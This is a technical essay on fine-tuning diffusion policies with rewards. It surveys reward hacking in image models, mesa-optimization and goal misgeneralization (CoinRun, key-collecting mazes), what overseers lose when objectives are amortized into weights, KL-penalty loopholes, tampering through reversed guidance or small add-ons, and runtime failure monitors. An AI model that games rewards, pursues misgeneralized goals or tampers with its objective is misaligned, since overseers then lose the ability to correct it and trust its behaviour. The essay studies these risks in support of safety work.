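Several newer methods train faster than Flow-GRPO by working with finished images instead of recorded denoising steps. They add fresh noise to each image and train the model to favor high-scoring images. Two of these methods, DiffusionNFT and AWM, are prone to reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues developed centered reward distillation (CRD) to limit reward hacking while keeping the speed.

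CRD uses the reverse calculation from the previous section, which recovers rewards from the log-probability ratios between a trained model and its reference. The unknown constant in that calculation is the same for every image from one prompt, so subtracting the average over a group of those images removes it. Training then makes the differences in the model's log-probability ratios, multiplied by λ, match the differences in reward. For example, subtracting the average from rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 leaves +0.3, 0 and −0.3. If the model's ratios give +0.1, 0 and −0.1, training widens the gaps. CRD estimates the ratios from changes in denoising error, much as FPO does.

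Centering doesn't limit over-optimization by itself, because training keeps updating the reference, which is a copy of the model. In one test that updated this copy quickly, the model ended up drawing plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied a reward for legible text but left out the rest of the scene. CRD therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. It multiplies the penalty by each image's reward, scaled from 0 to 1, so the model can change freely on low-scoring images but stays closer to its original behavior on high-scoring ones.

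Zhu and colleagues report these results for drawing text:

| Method | Text accuracy | Predicted beauty | Predicted preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59% | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| DiffusionNFT | 97% | 4.89 | −0.81 |
| AWM | 97% | 5.22 | −0.64 |
| AWM with classifier-free guidance | 96% | 5.35 | 0.96 |
| CRD | 92% | 5.33 | 0.87 |

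Zhu and colleagues used versions of DiffusionNFT and AWM from early in training because later ones had more severe reward hacking. Even so, these versions' preference scores without guidance are far below the original model's. CRD kept the original preference score while raising accuracy by 33 percentage points.

AWM with classifier-free guidance scored higher than CRD on all three measures. Zhu and colleagues object that AWM's images look oversaturated, a fault these scores may not reflect. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty did about as well as CRD, so CRD's main advantage over it is faster training. On composition, CRD reached 93% accuracy and was the only method to raise the original model's beauty score, from 5.39 to 5.44.

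Adding CRD's adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT also reduced reward hacking and produced fewer blank white backgrounds. This suggests that much of the protection comes from keeping the model close to the original, whichever training objective is used.

### Other ways to limit the damage

In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) survey more than 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO. They report that beauty and preference rewards tend to produce garish colors and extreme contrast, while rewards for matching the prompt tend to produce deformed objects.

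Some remedies protect diversity directly. DiverseGRPO sorts a prompt's images into groups by content and gives a bonus to images in small groups. According to the survey, this raised a measure of diversity by 13% to 18% without reducing quality. Another method, DRIFT, increased diversity by 9% to 43% at the same level of reward.

Other remedies change the update or the penalty. GRPO-Guard corrects PPO's clipping, which assumes that the ratios between new and old probabilities stay centered on 1. In Flow-GRPO the ratios drift below 1, so the clipping limits stop working as intended. DDRL keeps the model close to real data instead of to the original model, and its developers tested it with over a million hours of GPU time and 10,000 human evaluations. Its penalty, KL(data‖model), discourages the model from forgetting common kinds of images but, like Diffusion-QL's imitation loss, only weakly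 discourages bad samples that are missing from the data.

ConsistentRFT compares images at several levels of detail during training. According to the survey, it reduced visual artifacts by 49% and content errors, such as missing objects, by 38%, so more than half of each remained.

### What carries over to robots

The cases of reward hacking described here all come from image models. In Su and colleagues' experiments, most of DDPO's DNA sequences failed a separate check, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to images. But neither the image cases nor the DNA result shows how often it happens in robot or driving policies.

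Rewards for robots often leave less room for this kind of error. In DPPO's assembly tasks, the simulator registers whether the robot has completed a stage, so a policy can't earn the reward by misleading an image judge. It could still exploit unrealistic physics, as the Gaussian policy that could attach a table leg only in simulation may have done. Learned critics are more open to this kind of error, as DDPO's image judges were, especially in offline training, where no new experience corrects them.

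## Whether training the objective into the weights makes a predictor an agent

A policy can exploit a flawed reward without having a goal of its own. DDPO's image model wrote misspelled numbers on its pictures because similar pictures had scored well during training. That history explains the behavior whether or not the network represents anything like a score. Concluding that fine-tuning gives a policy a goal takes a longer argument:

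1. A guided diffusion policy is a predictor of behavior plus an external objective.
2. Fine-tuning produces similar behavior without the external objective.
3. Whatever drives that behavior must therefore be in the weights.
4. Something in the weights that drives a policy toward high-value actions is an internal goal.
5. A system with an internal goal is an agent, so fine-tuning has turned the predictor into an agent.

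The first three steps of the argument are roughly right, but the fourth fails because a network can produce actions that would serve a goal without representing the goal. The last step depends on what one means by an agent. Some fine-tuned policies may still have internal goals, but showing this takes evidence of how a policy responds to changes or of what happens inside it.

### The guided system before fine-tuning

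Diffuser fits the first step well, because its trajectory model and its objective are separate networks.

A predictor may also have goals, though. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) suggests that predicting people may require modeling how they pursue goals, and that a network that has learned to do this could use the same computation to pursue goals itself. A policy that imitates skilled demonstrators might therefore have some goal-directed structure before it receives any reward.

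The guided system may also be an agent already. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a system in which a critic learns to predict rewards and an actor learns to act on the critic's predictions. The paper argues that the two together steer the environment toward reward, even though the critic's only task is to predict accurately. Someone who modeled only the critic as making decisions might wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its environment. Much the same is true of a diffusion policy and its guide. If the pair already counts as an agent, fine-tuning moves the objective but doesn't create the agency.

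### What fine-tuning moves into the weights

QGPO and QIPO perform almost equally well, which is the best evidence that fine-tuning can reproduce guided behavior, since both methods aim at the same tilted distribution. But that comparison covers only offline training on simple tasks. Repeated rounds of training tilt the distribution further, and online training also gives the policy new experience. DIA, for example, learned to complete a full set of kitchen subtasks that no demonstration contained. A guide attached to the original imitator would have had few such sequences to steer toward. So we can't assume that a policy still behaves like the guided imitator after long online training.

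Once the critic is gone, an action depends only on the observation, the random noise and the weights, so something in the weights must still account for the good actions. But "drives" in the third step can refer either to what led training to produce these weights or to what makes the robot turn left now. The critic explains the weights, while the left turn is explained by some computation in the network that need not resemble the critic.

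Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that a product of optimization need not be an optimizer. A cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They also define a system's behavioral objective as the reward that a perfect inference method would recover from its behavior. Even a bottle cap has one, the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A relative reward is an objective of this kind, so recovering one doesn't show that the network uses it.

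### Storing good responses or searching for them

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Whether a fine-tuned policy meets this definition depends on its internal structure, so it can't be determined from the policy's behavior.

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, makes a similar distinction. A direct optimizer works out a solution for each situation it meets, as a chess program does by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns from many earlier solutions how to map a situation directly to a response. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the best solution for its objective, while the amortized one would only reproduce the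 distribution of solutions that its training data imply.

Guided Diffuser combines past learning with computation at decision time. Its trajectory model generates plausible plans based on past learning, and the reward model J improves each plan as it forms. Fine-tuning removes the guidance from J during planning. By this distinction, a fine-tuned policy is further than a guided planner from the usual picture of an agent that weighs outcomes before it acts.

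The denoising chain is the strongest reason to call the fine-tuned policy an optimizer, but it is not enough. An ideal QIPO network outputs ∇ log νᵢ + ∇Qᵢ/λ at each step, so the chain repeatedly moves a candidate action toward higher value. This resembles a search through actions, with the critic's gradient built into the directions. But every diffusion model moves its samples toward higher probability in this way, so by the same standard an ordinary image generator would be an optimizer with the goal of making typical pictures. The network outputs a direction at each step, and nothing requires it to predict an action's consequences or compare outcomes.

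The one-step policy OFQL outscored Diffusion-QL, so a policy can score well on the benchmark without searching across denoising steps. A multi-step policy might still search, and a single pass might include some planning.

Millidge thinks it is hard for a powerful optimizer to form within one pass of a current network, because the pass has a fixed length and search usually needs many repeated steps. An optimizer could also form across several passes if earlier ones can leave information for later ones. A denoising chain passes along the partly denoised action. For a seven-joint arm and a chunk of eight actions, that is 56 numbers, which must also become the robot's movements, so there is little room to record a complicated search.

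At the other extreme, a policy may do little more than store responses. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), researchers trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup in different places. They then put the cup in new places, added distracting objects and showed the policy images of a cat and a dog. In every case, the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training action sequences. It had learned only by imitation from a small dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds. But a reward could improve such a policy just by changing which stored sequence it retrieves, without the policy representing outcomes.

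Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training would favor search over stored responses. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own solution. Training can apply a total amount P of optimization, and the finished network can apply an amount x of its own in each situation. Building that ability uses up f(x) of the training. The total effort that goes into each situation is then

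(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose each unit of search (x) uses up 10 units of training. With five kinds of situation, adding a unit of search removes 2 units of tuning from each and gives back 1, so stored responses are better. With fifty, it removes only 0.2 from each, so search is better. A simulated body learning to run forward meets fairly few kinds of situation, while a robot working in strangers' homes meets a great many. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. They also expect pressure for fast computation to work against search, which is relevant here because robots have to act quickly.

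### Reward as reinforcement

Even if training produces an internal goal, that goal doesn't have to be the reward. Alex Turner argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which concerns policy gradient methods such as PPO, the algorithm behind DPPO. In one of his examples, a person presses a reward button whenever a system puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognizing trash and reaching for it. Computations about the button don't become stronger unless they were already helping to choose the actions.

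Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the target or getting rewarded.

Turner's argument applies fairly directly to DPPO. Its policy takes in positions and angles, or camera images, and the reward enters only through the updates, so the network could work well without representing reward. The argument is weaker against the broader idea of an internal goal, because a system that plans how to get trash into a can has a goal even if that goal isn't reward. Turner also notes that starting from a pretrained model, as DPPO does with a pretrained imitator, changes which computations are there to be strengthened, but doesn't analyze that case.

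### Whether a fine-tuned policy still predicts

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives the main reason to think that a predictor is still a predictor after fine-tuning. The paper treats fine-tuning and steering during sampling as two ways of approximating the same updated distribution. For a robot, this is the distribution of actions the demonstrators would take in its situation, given that the action was a good one.

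CFGRL is the most literal case of a predictor, because its imitation loss does not train the network to maximize anything. However, the labels marking which actions are good came from a critic.

The paper also argues that KL-penalized training succeeds because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximizes reward. Without the penalty, the optimal language model would always give the highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured what people want and the model had explored every possible text. Another method, Generative Distributional Control, gets comparable results by minimizing a slightly different divergence, and it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

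The predictive reading suits methods with a fixed reference policy and a substantial penalty much better than it suits long training with DPPO. *Conditioning Predictive Models* interprets a weaker penalty as stronger evidence, with a weak penalty treating the evidence as almost certain. Because each round of DPPO builds on the last, the effective penalty keeps weakening, and an action that the demonstrators almost never took can eventually become nearly certain. One can still call the result a prediction of the demonstrators' behavior under extremely strong evidence, but it gives very little information about what they normally do.

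The mathematical equivalence shows that a fine-tuned policy can be a predictor, but it doesn't rule out that the policy is also an agent. The Bayesian paper draws on a framework called control as inference, which describes decision-making as inference about actions, given a model of the environment and of the agent's preferences. A planner that compares the consequences of many actions and then samples from the tilted distribution satisfies the same equation as a network that has memorized the answers.

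### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose a more demanding test. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left, or the ice usually sent the mouse the wrong way, left would be the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches is an agent by this definition. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

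Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement learning policy generally fails this test because its weights are frozen. If someone rewired a robot so that the command for left moved it right, a fine-tuned diffusion policy would keep sending the old commands. Retraining would fix this, so the policy together with its training process counts as an agent. Similarly, they say that a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this.

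On this view, the training run was goal-directed and produced the policy. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

In DPPO's assembly task, the fine-tuned robot corrected a misaligned peg before letting go. That is a response to a different situation, and to pass the test the robot would also have to cope with a change in what its movements do. Some policies might manage this without retraining. For example, a network with memory that had trained on many robots with different wiring could try a command, see the result and adjust. The test therefore doesn't rule out agents with frozen weights, but fine-tuning alone gives no reason to expect one.

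### Scoring goal-directed behavior

One can also measure how goal-directed a policy looks from its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. For a single choice among k actions with utility U, their score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k)], with π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β · U(s,a))

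Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the policy π_β predicts the observed actions than random guessing does, where π_β pursues U with a consistency set by β. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

The score doesn't distinguish policies that favor high utility from those that favor low utility, but MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that is negative for the latter. In the earlier two-action example, the imitator picks the better action B only 20% of the time, so it scores −0.19 on this version. One round of training at λ = 0.5 raises the score to 0.05, two rounds raise it to 0.44 and three to 0.64. Fine-tuning therefore makes behavior look more goal-directed, especially when repeated.

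However, a guided policy with the same action probabilities gets the same MEG score. That score can support the claim that the behavior serves an objective, but it can't show where the objective is or what kind of computation produces the behavior.

The choice of outcomes also matters, because MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, given enough freedom in choosing the utility. Success at an easy task is also little evidence of goal-directedness. In a small gridworld, the score for the true reward fell as they enlarged the target area, because many policies could then succeed. They warn that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. For these reasons, they think examining a network's internals could have advantages, though they considered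 it less practical at the time.

### Changing what the outcomes are worth

Psychologists have a related test for telling goal-directed actions from habits. In a version that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used around 1980, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again, but without giving it food, so it can't learn during the test that pressing leads to something it now dislikes. If the rat presses less from the start, it is using what it knows about the outcome, and if it presses as before, the action is a habit.

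Suppose a robot can go to a room on the left worth 1 or a room on the right worth 0, and its reference policy chooses each half the time. At λ = 0.5, ideal guidance and ideal fine-tuning both send it left 88% of the time. Then something dangerous happens in the left room, and the room's value falls to −1. If an engineer gives a Diffuser-style planner an updated reward model, it will go left only 12% of the time, without any change to the trajectory model. The fine-tuned policy will still go left 88% of the time until someone retrains it.

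The planner with an external objective behaves like the goal-directed rat, and the policy with the objective in its weights behaves like the rat with a habit. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the five-step argument.

The comparison makes the planner look a little better than it is. Its reward model is also a frozen network and won't learn about the danger by itself. Having an engineer replace that model is closer to surgically changing the rat's tastes than to letting the rat discover the danger. The planner can still use the new values at once, because each plan includes the states it leads to.

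Many guided policies don't have that ability. QGPO's critic gives each action a single number for all future reward, with no record of which room the reward came from. When the left room loses its value, somebody has to retrain both the critic and the guide. An external critic can thus be as much a habit as a fine-tuned policy. The following table shows what an engineer would have to change in each system to get good behavior back:

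| System | The left room loses its value | The commands for left and right swap effects |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser with a reward model | Replace the reward model | Retrain the trajectory model |
| Imitator with a critic-based guide | Retrain the critic and guide | Retrain the critic and guide |
| Fine-tuned policy | Retrain the policy | Retrain the policy |

Diffuser benefits from predicting outcomes and evaluating them separately. Training could in principle produce the same separation inside one network, which would then have an internal goal in a fairly strong sense. To pass the devaluation test, the network would also need some way to receive the information that an outcome had lost its value, such as a written instruction.

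*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) records a successful run of a robot policy that follows written instructions. At each point where the policy generates new actions, the researchers change a noun in the instruction and generate the actions again with the same images and random noise, so any difference in the actions must come from the words. A devaluation test could use the same controls but replace the changed noun with a statement that an outcome is no longer wanted. A policy that merely switched to another named target would not pass, because the person would have done the evaluating.

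People can be either habitual or goal-directed by this test. Millidge notes that they respond mostly from habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and can plan when a task is new and important. A robot policy could likewise be habitual in some situations and goal-directed in others, so a single test result wouldn't be enough to classify it.

### Plans inside a network trained without a planner

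The objections to the fourth step show that an internal goal isn't necessary, but they don't show that one is unlikely. There is now good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce internal planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards alone, and its program contains no simulator or search procedure.

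They first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it, from which direction, and which way a box would next leave it. These probes did much better than probes that saw only the board. Taken together, the predictions from the network's activity formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

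A network may predict future moves without using the predictions, so Bush and colleagues tested this by editing them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random edits of the same size.

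Bush and colleagues also made the network wait five steps before moving, and the plans they decoded with probes became more accurate. The network's ability to solve extra levels after waiting appeared during training along with its internal plans.

This is the kind of evidence the fourth step needs, and it refutes any general claim that training without a planner can only produce habits. It doesn't show that fine-tuned diffusion policies plan. The Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one moment to the next, and its internal layout matches the board's grid. Short-sighted play also does badly in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a second game and in a network without recurrence, but they say it remains open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

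An internal plan wouldn't settle the fifth step either. A frozen Sokoban network might plan well under the usual rules but still fail Kenton and colleagues' test if the rules changed so that pushing a box pulled it. Other definitions require more. Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues cite, includes self-awareness, coherence and flexibility as well as planning. A policy that plans how to attach a table leg could therefore be an agent under one definition but clearly not under another.

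No one seems to have given a comparable demonstration of planning in a diffusion policy fine-tuned with rewards. The closest work looks for meaningful features inside large robot policies. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that Swann and colleagues found largely interpretable features in two such policies, π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, and could steer the robots with them. *RoboIRS* (2026) reviews several other ways to change a robot's behavior by editing a policy's internal activity, including one that compares activity from successful and failed attempts.

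These features affect the actions, which a probe alone cannot show. But a feature that represents speed or a certain object can change a movement without the network comparing outcomes. A diffusion policy's chunk of future actions is already a plan in a weak sense. We still lack evidence that the network predicts where those actions lead and revises them when the result is bad. Bush and colleagues' procedure could test for this. In the peg task, for example, one could probe for the peg's future position, edit that prediction and see whether the robot's movements change accordingly.

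### Goals that differ from the reward

Reinforcement learning can also produce competent behavior directed at the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train networks to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the player usually ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the player to find it anywhere.

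Langosco and colleagues saw a different version in a maze with keys and chests. The policy was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Its behavior suggests that it had come to pursue keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means to the reward.

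Their most relevant experiment compares the policy with its own critic. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the area next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the player ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, even though the critic gave the highest value to the area just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, although the critic had learned to value something like reaching the wall.

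So training against a critic doesn't copy the critic's objective into the weights. A guide built from that critic would have pulled the player back toward the wall, while the trained policy ran past it. The two behave the same when the player can't pass the wall, so comparing them on ordinary levels would not reveal the difference. This also weakens the third step of the argument, which depends on the objective in the weights being the same one that was in the guide.

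The CoinRun policy may not have an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work doesn't demonstrate optimization inside the network. "Move right and avoid obstacles" could be a set of stored responses that happens to carry over to new levels. Goal misgeneralization can therefore occur in an agent with the wrong goal or in a policy with no goal, and the damage could be similar in both cases.

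It is unclear whether anyone has shown this failure in a fine-tuned diffusion policy, though the conditions for it are easy to meet. A robot that always trains with the bowl on the left could learn either to put cubes in the bowl or to put them on the left. Both would earn full reward in training, and moving the bowl would show which one it had learned.

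## What overseers lose and keep when the guide is gone

A robot that has learned to put cubes on the left instead of in the bowl needs correcting whether or not it has an internal goal. What the person in charge can do about it depends on which parts of the system are still separate. The table assumes that the developer has deleted every critic the robot can act without:

| System | Read the objective | Change its strength | Replace it | Remove it | See the plan | Trace a failure |
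|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided trajectory model (Diffuser) | Score any plan | Guidance weight | Swap the reward model | Set the weight to 0 | Future states and actions | Check the plan and its score; rerun unguided |
| Diffusion-QL | No | Retrain | Retrain | Train an imitator | Next action | Nothing to compare with |
| DPPO | Only the simulator's reward | Retrain | Retrain | Load the pretrained weights | Action chunk | Compare with the pretrained policy |
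| QIPO | No | Retrain | Retrain | Load the imitation weights, if saved | Next action | Compare with the imitator, if saved |
| CFGRL | Only the training labels | Weight w, roughly | Retrain, or give a new goal | Set w to 0 | Actions only | Rerun with a blank label |
| DSRL | No | Retrain the noise policy | Train another noise policy | Draw random noise | Action chunk | Rerun with random noise |

Diffusion-QL is the hardest to undo because it trains on imitation and the critic together from the start. The developer has no earlier imitation-only policy to go back to and has to train one from the dataset. QIPO begins with plain imitation, so the developer can go back to that policy if they saved a copy.

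DPPO's reward is often a few lines of simulator code, such as a check that the table leg is attached. Anyone with the code can read exactly what training rewarded, which isn't possible with a learned critic, but the code doesn't show what the policy learned. Similarly, CFGRL's labels show which recorded actions the critic scored higher, but not why.

Having separate trajectory and reward models helps most when tracing a failure. Suppose a robot running Diffuser knocks a cup off a table. If the plan showed the cup staying put, the trajectory model predicted wrongly. If the plan showed it falling and still got a high score, the reward model is at fault. Rerunning the planner from the same state without guidance shows whether guidance made the fall more likely. With DPPO, an engineer can run the pretrained policy from the same state to see whether fine-tuning introduced the fault, but not whether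 the reward was bad or the policy learned the wrong behavior from a good one.

### Losing the objective and losing the plan

Diffusion-QL differs from Diffuser both in amortizing the objective into the policy's weights and in generating only actions, without future states. QGPO also generates only actions but keeps its objective in an external guide, so its operator can turn the guide off but never sees a predicted future. A trajectory model fine-tuned on its own guided plans, as in AdaptDiffuser, still outputs future states. Operators therefore lose the visible plan because the model generates only actions, not because of amortization. Amortization removes their direct access to the objective and, in most cases, an easy way to adjust or replace it.

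A visible plan is also a limited safeguard. Diffuser replans after every action, so the robot may never carry out the rest of the plan that a person approved.

Adding a separate prediction model to an action policy can restore some information about what its actions would lead to. *DynaGuide* (2025) adds a network that predicts the result of a proposed chunk of 16 actions and steers the policy toward goals given at run time. The prediction is a grid of 256 image patches with 384 numbers each, so a person would need a decoder to interpret it. But the operator can change the goal without retraining the policy.

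### How much an external objective reveals

An external reward model is a neural network too, and having a copy of it doesn't make it understandable. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, says that researchers treat most reward models as black boxes that output a score without an explanation people can follow.

The clearest evidence comes from reward models for text. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token reply to value-laden prompts (a token is a word or part of one). Models with similar training objectives scored the replies quite differently. Rewording a prompt changed the scores, common words scored too high, and some models were biased for or against certain identity groups. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced such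 biases to the language models that developers build reward models from. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data.

These findings weaken the claim that fine-tuning destroys a readable objective, since the objective may never have been readable. But Christian could find the faults because a separate reward model returns a score for any input, however unlikely. A robot's critic can be tested the same way, though not exhaustively. A chunk of eight actions for a seven-joint arm has 56 numbers, and trying ten values for each would take 10⁵⁶ evaluations.

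Splitting the score into named parts would help more. The survey describes ArmoRM, a reward model for text with separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A robot's reward model could score speed, force and distance from people separately. An operator could then give more weight to distance at run time, which is much harder once a policy has been trained on the combined score.

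Developers can also keep the critic after training. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, turn a copy of an image model into a critic that scores noisy images directly. They use it to train the image model and then to guide the trained model during sampling. A saved critic lets overseers see the scores that shaped training. Those scores may still not match what the policy does, as in CoinRun, where the player ran past the place its critic scored highest.

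### Restoring the original weights

Keeping the original policy takes little storage. At two bytes per weight, π₀'s 3.3 billion parameters take up 6.6 gigabytes. Ding and colleagues designed CFG-Policy to preserve the original by freezing the pretrained model.

Restoring the original weights removes the trained objective completely, along with the skill that came with it. In DSRL's cube task, for example, the robot would go back to failing most of its attempts. The restored policy also has whatever faults it learned from the demonstrators. Before anyone restores the weights, somebody has to notice that the fine-tuned policy is doing something wrong.

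### What a KL penalty leaves open

With a KL penalty, overseers can be more confident that a fine-tuned policy still behaves much like the original. But the penalty limits only the average difference between the two policies, and a rare but disastrous action barely affects that average.

Suppose the original policy takes some dangerous action once in a million decisions, and the fine-tuned policy takes it once in a hundred but otherwise behaves the same. Over 100 decisions, the fine-tuned robot has a 63% chance of taking the dangerous action at least once, yet the KL divergence between the policies is only about 0.08. In the earlier two-action example, raising the probability of the better action from 0.2 to 0.65 gave a divergence of 0.47, almost six times as much. At λ = 0.5, a critic that overrates the dangerous action by 4.6 is enough to make the fine-tuned policy optimal.

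Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a stronger result for rewards with heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the original policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average, with a divergence of about 0.01. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy looks almost unchanged and scores extremely well, but is no more useful than before.

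Today's reward models may not behave this way. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for text, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails, for which a small divergence does limit the gain. Their result also can't occur with a bounded reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the dangerous action in the earlier example still can, because it needs only one moderate error. An external guide with the same tilted distribution as its target has the same problem, so it isn't a reason to keep the objective external.

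Researchers also disagree about what the penalty does for typical behavior. Liang and colleagues found that it slowed training, but that image models with and without it exploited the reward in similar ways once they reached similar scores. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, the penalty preserved image quality at nearly the same accuracy. The evidence that a penalty helps seems stronger so far, because those experiments measured quality on separate prompts, while Liang and colleagues describe a qualitative similarity.

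### Who can change the objective

If an operator can replace the guide, so can an intruder. The intruder may only need to change one number, because a negative guidance weight steers the robot toward the actions the reward model rates worst. In the two-action example, reversing the guidance at λ = 0.5 lowers the probability of the better action from 0.2 to about 0.03. This is a serious weakness if the reward model is meant to keep the robot away from people.

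Training the objective into the weights removes that control but offers less protection than one might expect. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) froze a robot model with 7 billion parameters and trained an add-on with 256 adjustable numbers. They had a harmless aim, which was to make a simulated robot carry objects higher. After reinforcement learning, it carried bowls 85 mm higher in one training task and 44 mm higher in the other, with a 93% success rate. Such runs averaged 7.8 hours on two graphics cards. Someone with access to the weights could train a harmful habit in much the same way.

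Hiding the weights doesn't prevent all tampering, because anyone who controls the starting noise can still steer the policy, as Wagenmaker and colleagues did with DSRL. Guided and fine-tuned policies both need protection against tampering, and a guided system has more parts to protect.

### The time that guidance takes

Robots have to act on time, which is a good practical reason to remove a guide. In *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026), the unguided policy takes about 484 milliseconds to produce 15 actions. Guidance from a model that predicts the future adds about 525 milliseconds, more than doubling the total time.

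*RynnValue* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidates, scores the imagined trajectories and picks the one expected to reduce the remaining task time most. Choosing among four candidates takes about 1.44 seconds, but the robot executes the resulting 16 actions in 0.53 seconds and then has to wait for the next set. Choosing between two takes about 0.8 seconds, which is still too slow for continuous movement.

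The added delay can be smaller. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports tests on a robot that takes 15 actions per second, or one every 66.7 milliseconds. Guidance increased the delay between observation and action from two steps to three. Checking candidates without guidance took some extra time but still fit within two steps.

Kim's method shows that much of this cost is avoidable. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, estimates the value of a partly denoised sample by looking a little further along the chain, where it is clearer what the sample will become. If zₜ is the current sample and v the model's velocity, the lookahead sample is

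z_s = zₜ − (t − s) · v(zₜ,t), with s < t

The guidance is the gradient of the value at z_s with respect to zₜ. Computing it exactly requires a backward pass through the large policy network, so Kim trains a small network to output the guidance directly. The small network adds only 3% to 5% to the policy's running time, and it gave the highest success rates of the methods compared on two simulated robot benchmarks.

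This is also amortization, but it stores the result in a separate network that an operator can scale or switch off without changing the policy. The robot version needs a new small network for each task. Speed is therefore a reason to do some of the optimization in advance, though not necessarily in the policy's own weights.

### Detecting failures during a run

Overseers who can't inspect the objective can still watch for signs that the robot is about to fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for diffusion and flow policies. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and, at the same time, its choice of actions becomes uncertain.

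To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a network on observations from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The two networks' outputs agree on familiar observations and tend to diverge on new ones. To measure uncertainty, the program samples many action chunks for the same observation and calculates their entropy, which is low when the actions form a few tight clusters. A robot that could go either left or right around an obstacle therefore doesn't count as uncertain, although its possible actions are far apart.

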